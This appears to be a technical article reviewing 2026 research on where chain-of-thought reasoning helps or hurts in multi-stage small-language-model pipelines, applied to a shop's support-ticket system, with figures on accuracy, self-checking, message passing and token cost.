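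Żywot and colleagues write that thinking in the sub-agents harmed performance on GAIA, but in their own results the score rose from 12.7% to 15.8%, or five more correct answers out of 165. When the orchestrator was already thinking, adding thinking to the sub-agents gained three more correct answers. Both differences could be chance, so the results don't show that thinking in the sub-agents is harmful, but it does add a lot of time for a small and uncertain gain.

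The large gains on AIME and GPQA aren't good evidence about planning either. With thinking on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME and 5 instead of 72 on GPQA, so it was solving the problems itself. The same model thinking without tools or sub-agents scored 36.7% on AIME and 50.0% on GPQA.

The system's further advantage on those problems seems to come from its memory, which at every turn gives the orchestrator its own analysis of the question and a short record of earlier steps. Without the memory, the scores fell to 36.7% and 50.5%, almost the same as the model's scores alone. GAIA, where the orchestrator still used tools, is a better test of whether thinking helps a model direct others.

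When the orchestrator used thinking, the size of the sub-agents made little difference on GAIA. The system scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion. Without thinking, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. A builder with limited hardware could therefore use the larger model for planning and a very small one for narrow tasks.

All of this concerns a trained thinking mode in one family of models. Adding "think step by step" to an orchestrator's prompt might do much less. The support-ticket pipeline has no orchestrator, because code decides what runs next. Its category stage has the most similar job, since its label steers the later stages. That makes it a sensible place to try reasoning first, though with only four labels it may not need it.

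### Five roles on one small model

Splitting a job among several model calls can also do more harm than good. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent does better than several on questions that combine facts, if both use the same number of thinking tokens. Prajapati and Mohite compared their five-role pipeline with simpler methods on GSM8K and on the programming tasks in HumanEval. All the methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tokens and times are averages for GSM8K:

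| Method | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0 | 96.3 | 295 | 4.7 |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0 | 56.0 | 8,688 | 57.5 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0 | 81.7 | 3,098 | 30.4 |
| Two calls, the second checking the first | 86.2 | 66.5 | 416 | 6.5 |

The JSON version ran on smaller samples, of 200 mathematics problems and 50 programming tasks, instead of 500 and 164.

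Prajapati and Mohite conclude that the format in which roles communicate matters more than how many roles there are. The 37-point difference on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance. However, they rewrote every role's prompt when they dropped JSON, so the format wasn't the only thing that changed.

They also report that the model wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time. If any malformed record ruined the answer, and the failures were independent, the pipeline would have solved at most 0.7⁵ = 17% of the problems. It solved 45%. The later roles must often have worked around broken records, so this estimate was too pessimistic here.

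The prompt for the single call, which scored 75.0%, began with "Solve step by step." That score is therefore for chain of thought, not direct answers, and comparing it with the pipeline's score can't show what reasoning adds.

The one-call prompt also seems to have been weak. The first call of the two-call method used a different prompt and, on its own, scored 85.4% with 376 tokens, a gain of 10.4 points over the original call. The plain-text pipeline gained 7.0 points and used about eight times as many tokens. Tang and Zhao measured 91.4% for the same model on GSM8K, although Prajapati and Mohite ran a compressed version that may be less accurate. A builder should try to improve a single call before replacing it with several.

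### A checking call that broke working programs

In the two-call method, the model used the second call to check its own work. On GSM8K, the check corrected five wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. On HumanEval, the model solved 156 of the 164 tasks in the first call. The check then fixed 4 programs and broke 51, which lowered the score from 95.1% to 66.5%.

Prajapati and Mohite traced this to the prompt's wording, which required the model to always present the final function in a code block. The model therefore rewrote programs that already worked and introduced bugs. They ran the check again on all 164 programs with a prompt that didn't force a rewrite. This time the check fixed two programs and broke none, for a score of 96.3%.

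They also tried skipping the check whenever the first output contained a complete block of code. This exempted 163 of the 164 programs, which prevented nearly all of the damage but also nearly all of the repairs. The one program still forced through a rewrite ended up broken.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rule for when a second attempt is worthwhile. Let *R* be the share of wrong answers that a second attempt repairs, and *D* the share of right answers that it damages. If a proportion *π* of the answers sent for a second attempt are wrong, the attempt raises accuracy when *πR* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D*, or

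*π* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

On HumanEval, the original check repaired 4 of 8 wrong programs (*R* = 50%) and damaged 51 of 156 right ones (*D* = 33%). It would have helped only if at least 40% of the programs it checked were wrong, but the system sent it every program, and only 5% were wrong. On GSM8K, *R* was only 7%, but *D* was 0.2%, which puts the threshold at about 3%. Since 15% of the first answers were wrong, checking every answer helped.

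The shop's checking stage outputs only `send` or `hold`, so it can delay a good draft but can't damage it. If the shop later lets this stage rewrite replies, it should first measure *R* and *D* on old tickets, and allow the model to leave a draft unchanged.

### Passing on the chain or only the answer

After a stage reasons, the builder can pass the next stage the whole chain or just the result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Copies of a model first answered each question separately. One copy then received another's answer, either alone or with the full reasoning, and could revise its own.

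The team looked at cases where exactly one of the two had been right at the start. The table shows how often the receiver corrected a wrong answer and how often it kept a right one, in per cent. The first figure in each pair is for the answer alone and the second for the full reasoning:

| Model and questions | Corrected a wrong answer | Kept a right answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 38.8 → 80.2 | 80.2 → 42.2 | 48 |
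| Qwen3-4B, school science | 38.8 → 80.6 | 63.3 → 34.7 | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 39.1 → 51.1 | 70.7 → 52.2 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 56.1 → 74.6 | 63.2 → 47.4 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exams | 31.5 → 77.2 | 85.9 → 46.7 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 50.9 → 70.4 | 65.7 → 44.4 | 52 |

Sending the full reasoning made the receiver more likely to change its answer in every row of results, whether the sender was right or wrong. Letting the receiver reconsider without a message had little effect. In that condition, Qwen3-4B corrected 6.9% of its wrong answers on the medical questions and kept 98.3% of its right ones.

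The last column follows from the other figures. If the sender is right in a share *q* of these cases, the receiver's accuracy after revising is

*q* × (share corrected) + (1 − *q*) × (share kept)

The break-even figure is the value of *q*, in per cent, at which both kinds of message give the same accuracy. The full reasoning is better when *q* is above this figure. Most of the values are close to 50%, so a rough rule is to pass on the full reasoning if the earlier stage is usually right when the two stages disagree. The rule can't be more exact because each share in the table comes from only 92 to 116 cases.

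Total accuracy can hide these effects because models agree on most questions. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) had models share short explanations while answering school science questions. They were right 88.0% of the time with the real explanations and 88.7% when the explanations were shuffled so that they no longer belonged to the answers beside them.

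A wrong answer can mislead the next stage even when it is passed on without its chain of thought. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied pairs in which one model drafts an answer and another reviews it with access to the evidence. None of their five reviewers, which included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, is known to have under 10 billion parameters. In 2,667 cases the reviewer could answer correctly on its own, but seeing the draft made it answer wrongly in 297 of them (11.1%). The highest rate for one reviewer on one task was 32%. The team checked 82 of these errors and found that 77 repeated the draft's wrong answer.

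A draft's conclusion alone can lead a reviewer to give up a right answer. Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On questions that combine several facts, two of the three reviewers then gave up a right answer in 11% to 25% of cases. On database queries, the change had almost no effect. The small models that Garcia tested copied the last line of a finished chain even more often.

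Telling the reviewer to reason didn't reliably protect it from errors in the draft. With step-by-step prompting on HotpotQA, the share of right answers that the draft overturned stayed about the same for three models and rose from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that the earlier model "oddly picks" the wrong director, then gave the same answer "for consistency". Telling the reviewer to put the evidence first made no clear difference.

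A chain that ends in a wrong answer can still contain something useful. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering problem on which five messages all proposed wrong answers. One message answered 1.73 mm but contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm. The model that combined the messages was right in 13 of 40 runs with that message and in none of 20 without it. Both models in the study were large, at 31 and 120 billion parameters, and the team found no practical way to identify useful mistakes in advance.

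Passing on the original evidence often works better than passing on the chain or a summary of it. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared ways for agents to share facts that only some of them had. Forwarding the original sentences worked best, and a neutral paraphrase did nearly as well. When a model extracted claims from the agents' messages without seeing the original sentences, accuracy fell by 23 to 58 points. The shop's drafting stage should therefore get the customer's message, as it already does, along with the category.

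#### Old notes and new reasoning

Chains can also go out of date. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), small models had to move log files into an archive and leave locked files alone. A background job occasionally toggled a file's lock and reported which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked. The models could always work this out from the full history, which they were given.

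One experiment varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. With reasoning at each step, the rate was about 2%, and keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only 0.5 percentage points more. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning helped more, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

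Old notes helped a model that wasn't reasoning only while they were still true. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 situations in which a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then announced a change that locked it. When it didn't reason again, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases without notes and in 31 with them. Reasoning at that step made both models respond more to the announcement, but Qwen3-8B with notes still moved the file in 21 cases.

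The shop could have the same problem. The first stage might write in its chain that the parcel hasn't moved for a week, and code might then fetch a shipping record showing that it arrived this morning. A drafting stage that gets the old chain and answers without reasoning may apologise for a parcel the customer already has. It would be safer to give the drafting stage the new record without the chain, and let it reason for itself if it needs to.

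These tests don't match the shop's pipeline exactly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both models answered the same question, while most pipeline stages do different jobs. A builder can still log every chain for staff to read without passing it to the next model. The chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the prompt by default, so a builder who wants to keep it has to change that setting.

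### Tokens and seconds for each ticket

With reasoning, the category stage's output grows from about 4 tokens to 70, an increase of 66. Suppose the shop adds a chain of the same length to every stage. The lengths of the other outputs here are guesses, and the times assume that the model writes 60 tokens a second, close to the speed of Prajapati and Mohite's single calls on a personal computer:

| Stage | Tokens, direct | Tokens, with a chain | Seconds, direct | Seconds, with a chain |
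|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | 60 | 126 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Assign a category | 4 | 70 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Draft a reply | 150 | 216 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Check the reply | 2 | 68 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Whole pipeline | 216 | 480 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

Reasoning at every stage more than doubles the tokens and the time. The stages run in sequence, so every chain adds its full 1.1 seconds to the total. An extra 4.4 seconds hardly matters for an email, but it would be noticeable in a live chat.

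If the later stages also read all the earlier chains, the second stage reads 66 extra tokens, the third 132 and the fourth 198. That adds 396 tokens of input per ticket. With *n* stages and chains of *c* tokens, the total is

*c* *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so it grows roughly with the square of the number of stages. Models read tokens much faster than they write them, so this costs less than it may seem for four short stages. It matters more in systems that take many turns. Żywot and colleagues found that thinking nearly doubled the tokens per question, from 10,100 to 19,500, when a single 8-billion-parameter model reread its whole history at every turn. Their system with short summaries used at most 11,700.

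If reasoning raises the category stage's accuracy by *g* percentage points, the shop pays for 66 × 100/*g* extra tokens for each additional correct label. That is 3,300 tokens for a gain of 2 points and 13,200 for half a point. Either amount probably costs little compared with having a member of staff deal with a misrouted ticket. Whether to use reasoning at this stage is more likely to depend on the delay and any new parse failures.

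The ratio by which output grows is a misleading measure for stages with very short outputs, where it is better to count the tokens that reasoning adds. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) divides the gain in points by this ratio and treats a score above 1 as efficient. Reasoning adds the same 66 tokens to the category and drafting stages, but it multiplies the category stage's output by 17.5 and the drafting stage's by only 1.44. The category stage would therefore need a gain of more than 17.5 points to count as efficient, while the drafting stage would need just over 1.44.

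Wani and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. They found that reasoning gave the best returns on tasks where each step depends on the one before, and poor returns on recalling knowledge. They recommend switching reasoning on by type of task, which in a pipeline means deciding stage by stage.

A system can also decide how much each step should reason as it runs. In *INFRAMIND* (2026), a controller chooses a model and one of three prompts at each step, based partly on how busy the models are and how much time is left. The prompts ask for a direct answer, two or three steps of reasoning, or thorough reasoning with checks. *PORA* (2026) trains a similar controller, because long reasoning at one step can use up a budget that later steps need. Four short calls per ticket hardly justify a controller, but the shop could use a simple rule instead, such as skipping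 the category stage's reasoning in live chat.

To find out which stages should reason, the shop would ideally test all 16 combinations of reasoning on or off across the four stages. It can start with five versions of the pipeline, one with no reasoning and four with reasoning at a single stage. It should score the final replies as well as each stage's output, because improving one stage may not improve the reply. A more accurate category helps little if the drafting stage was already writing the right reply despite the wrong label, and reasoning that helps one stage may not help the reply if the next stage can't parse the result.
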